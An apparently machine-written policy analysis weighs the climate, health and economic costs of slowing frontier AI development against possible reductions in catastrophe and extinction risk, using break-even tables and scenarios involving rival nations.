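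These percentages all rest on assumed inputs. The AI Futures Project offered the 75% "for the sake of example" and guessed that a cap on risk could reduce it to 40%. Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause would produce that 40%, and he says his numbers are not estimates. He also cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the danger at 5% to 10%. If AI takes 36 months instead of 18 to pass through the dangerous period, the share of five-year services lost under the stricter rule rises from 13% to 43%.

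### How much carbon a year's delay would cost

The services in Gan's model include everything that customers buy, so the model gives no separate figure for the climate. The table gives a rough estimate of how large the climate loss from a year's delay could be. It assumes that stronger AI would bring emissions savings that grow for a few years and then level off at 5.4 GtCO2e a year, the top of the Stern range, and compares them with the same savings a year late.

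| Savings (GtCO2e) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 1.0 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 20.2 |
| A year late | 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 14.8 |
| Loss | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 5.4 |

The total loss from a one-year delay is one year of savings at the final level. This holds for any path that levels off, however slowly it rises, because starting the whole path a year later removes one year from the end.

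The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in 2021 that every 1,000 Gt of carbon dioxide warms the world by about 0.45°C, and this figure is usually used to convert emissions into warming. At that rate, a loss of 5.4 Gt adds about 0.002°C, or between 0.0015°C and 0.0034°C using the panel's likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. More than half of the 5.4 Gt comes from food, and part of that is methane, which warms the planet strongly for a decade or two and then mostly disappears. The added warming would therefore be somewhat more than 0.002°C over the next 20 years and somewhat less in the long run.

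The US Environmental Protection Agency put the social cost of carbon at $190 a tonne in 2023. At that price, the loss is worth about $1 trillion.

AI might do much better than the Stern estimate. At the extreme, suppose it would end all carbon dioxide emissions, about 43 Gt a year. Delaying that by a year would add about 0.02°C of warming and cause about $8 trillion of damage. Including the other greenhouse gases raises the damage to $11 trillion. Only AI that also took carbon dioxide out of the air could save more.

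Both figures probably overstate the cost of pacing. They assume that every tonne saved depends on stronger models, although existing tools could deliver much of the 5.4 Gt. If only a tenth of those savings had to wait for stronger models, the loss would be about $100 billion. They also assume that delaying a model by a year delays the savings by a full year, which is unlikely where laboratories and factories are the bottleneck.

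### The reduction in extinction risk that would pay for it

A year's delay could justify its trillion-dollar cost by lowering the chance of human extinction. If each of the world's 8.2 billion lives is valued at $1 million, extinction would cost $8,200 trillion, before counting future generations. The delay would then break even if it lowered the chance of extinction by 1/8,200, or about 0.01 percentage points. If AI would have ended all carbon dioxide emissions, the delay would have to lower the chance by about 0.1 percentage points.

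The $1 million is deliberately low, at less than a tenth of the value US agencies use. A higher value makes delay easier to justify. The table shows how changing one input at a time affects the break-even point.

| Input | AI would save 5.4 Gt a year | AI would end all carbon dioxide emissions |
|---|---|---|
| $190 a tonne, $1 million a life, one year | 0.013 points | 0.10 points |
| $84 a tonne, as in DICE with weak policy | 0.006 | 0.04 |
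| $1,000 a tonne | 0.07 | 0.5 |
| $10 million a life | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| $100,000 a life | 0.13 | 1.0 |
| Two years of delay | 0.025 | 0.20 |

The $1,000 row comes from a 2024 estimate by the economists Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig that a tonne of carbon dioxide does more than $1,000 of damage. Combining that with a value of $100,000 per life would give 0.7 and 5 points. But this combination makes little sense, because many of the losses from climate change are deaths, so anyone who values a life at $100,000 should also lower the estimated damage per tonne.

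The calculation can also be done in deaths instead of money. Daniel Bressler estimated in 2021 that if climate policy stays weak, about 4,400 extra tonnes of carbon dioxide cause one death by the end of the century. On that estimate, losing 5.4 Gt of savings would kill about 1.2 million people, or 0.015% of everyone alive. Losing 43 Gt would kill nearly 10 million, or 0.12%. These percentages are close to the ones in the first row, so the result doesn't depend much on putting a price on life. Even the lower death toll would make a delay a terrible policy if it achieved nothing.

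If the chance of extinction from AI is 5%, a year of safety work has to reduce that chance by only one part in 400 to offset the smaller loss, or one part in 50 to offset the larger. The reduction would have to be greater for someone who thinks that people would usually survive losing control of AI. If one such catastrophe in ten led to extinction and the others did no harm, the fractions would be one in 40 and one in five, though few people would consider permanent loss of control harmless.

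A year's delay is much harder to justify as protection against smaller catastrophes. If the hijacked network that Amodei fears did $500 billion of damage, a delay that cost $1 trillion in lost climate savings wouldn't be worthwhile even if it were certain to prevent the attack. A delay that cost $100 billion would have to lower the chance of the attack by at least 20 percentage points. So the case for a general slowdown rests mostly on the worst outcomes.

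### Tipping points

The social cost of carbon may undercount abrupt and irreversible changes, such as the collapse of an ice sheet. Even a tiny amount of warming could trigger one.

Suppose warming will stop somewhere between 1.5°C and 4°C, and a threshold is equally likely to lie at any temperature in that range. An extra 0.0024°C raises the chance of crossing the threshold by about 0.1 percentage points. If crossing it did $500 trillion of damage, several times the world's yearly output, the expected damage would be about $0.5 trillion. That raises the break-even point from 0.013 to 0.018 percentage points. If AI would have ended all carbon dioxide emissions, the break-even point rises from 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points.

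Even if crossing the threshold would kill everyone, which hardly any climate scientist expects, the break-even point would be only about 0.1 points in the first case and 0.9 in the second. Tipping points are a good reason to cut emissions faster by every available means, but delaying one of those means by a year changes the temperature too little to add much to the danger.

### Cures and growth

A delay would also postpone benefits unrelated to the climate, and these could be much larger. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

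If stronger AI would eventually prevent a third of the world's 62 million yearly deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to about 20 million deaths, some 17 times as many as delaying 5.4 Gt of climate savings would. The break-even point would then rise to 0.25 points, or to about 0.75 if AI would prevent nearly all deaths. If AI would make the world economy a tenth larger, a year's delay would cost around $12 trillion, more than delaying the end of all carbon dioxide emissions by a year would.

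This is a much stronger objection to pacing than the climate is. Delay is still worthwhile if a year of safety work lowers the chance of extinction by a full percentage point, as McAleese guessed. But someone who thinks the total risk is only 1% could reasonably conclude that the cures matter more. A year without stronger models might delay cures by less than a year, though, because a trial of a heart drug takes years however quickly a model designs the molecule.

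### Delays of many years

A one-year delay may not satisfy the people who want to slow down. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, the loss is ten times the figures above. If AI would have saved 5.4 Gt a year, the loss is 54 Gt and $10 trillion. If AI would have ended all carbon dioxide emissions, the loss is 430 Gt and $82 trillion, with about 0.2°C of extra warming, which is no longer negligible.

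Each year of delay does about the same harm to the climate, but each further year may add less safety. In Gan's main scenario, a year of safety research at the usual level removes about 64% of the remaining risk. If the risk starts at 10%, the first year lowers it by 6.4 percentage points, the second by 2.3, the fourth by 0.3 and the fifth by 0.1. A sixth year would then do more harm than good if AI would end all carbon dioxide emissions. If AI would instead cut emissions by 5.4 Gt a year, delay would stop being worthwhile after about seven years.

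Slower safety research would justify a longer wait. If each year removed only 10% of the remaining danger, the tenth year would still lower it by about 0.4 percentage points. The loss from waiting would also shrink over time if governments cut emissions by other means, because AI would have fewer emissions left to prevent.

### Rivals who do not slow down

The most common objection to pacing is that somebody else will carry on. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, the world may get the same dangerous technology from a less careful developer. Amodei shares this worry and says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

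The AI Futures Project estimates that China is 4 to 8 months behind the United States in AI. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped, because much of China's progress comes from learning from American models and methods. The United States could therefore delay for several months to a year, and American companies could speed up again if China was about to overtake them. The group also says these companies can't yet protect their models from foreign spies, so if they race ahead now, China might steal the result. Slowing down while improving security could even lengthen the American lead.

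Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and that the United States has other ways to hold China back, such as export controls on chips.

The objection succeeds if delay makes a rival likely enough to overtake the leading country. Suppose the leader would run a 10% risk of catastrophe by building superintelligence at full speed and a 9% risk with pacing, while a rival that overtook it would run a 15% risk. If q is the chance of being overtaken because of the delay, the total risk with pacing is 9% + 6% × q. Pacing lowers the total risk only if q is below one in six (16.7%). Counting the climate savings lost in a year's delay barely changes this limit. It stays at about one in six if the savings are 5.4 Gt, and falls to 15% if AI would end all carbon dioxide emissions. The risk of being overtaken should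 therefore weigh much more in a decision to slow down than lost climate savings.

The objection that rivals will keep advancing at full speed also weakens the climate case against pacing. If a Chinese laboratory discovers a cheap way to make clean steel, the atmosphere benefits as much as if an American one had. A critic who makes this objection can't also argue that a slowdown at home would delay the world's climate inventions by a full year.

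An agreement would be better than a lead that runs out after a year. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its existing talks with China to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways to check compliance. According to the AI Futures Project, such an agreement could provide years or even decades of extra time. The main danger is that chips would pile up in the meantime. If the agreement collapsed, companies could use them all at once, and AI might advance faster than if nobody had slowed down.

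### Does the extra time make AI safer?

All of this assumes companies would learn something useful during the delay. Fist, Khan and colleagues accept in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that there is evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but they question other parts of the employees' case for pacing. Mowshowitz wants more caution than Amodei does and considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate. If he is right, a year under those standards might achieve little.

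Anthropic's own short delay is weak evidence that companies would use the time. The Straits Times reports that the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. But that count doesn't show how much the danger fell, because most of the issues could have been trivial, and fixing them doesn't change what a model tends to do.

Because the break-even point is so low, doubt about whether safety research would work is not enough reason to reject a delay. If a year of research has a 90% chance of being useless and a 10% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point, the expected reduction is 0.1 percentage points, which is enough to offset even the larger climate loss.

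Delay could also make catastrophe more likely. In Gan's scenario, if safety research achieves nothing, setting minimum shares for customers and safety research raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the world spends longer with each dangerous model. Restricting AI research to older models raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the extra time comes late, when the models are most dangerous. Either increase would matter far more than pacing's effect on the climate.

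In the ten versions of Gan's model, minimum shares lower the chance of catastrophe by 15 to 71 percentage points when safety research works. Even with the smallest of these reductions, the rule lowers risk on average if the chance that safety research is useless is below about 74%. The rule can therefore help even if safety research is more likely than not to be useless, but this threshold depends on the same assumed inputs as the rest of his results.

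A government that doubted the value of delay could choose a rule that doesn't delay new models. In another version of Gan's model, companies take computing power for safety research only from their customers' share, so new models arrive on schedule. If the research turns out to be useless, the risk is no higher than before. Under this rule, any loss to climate work would fall on people who use today's models, who would have less computing power for jobs such as planning repairs or reading shipping records.
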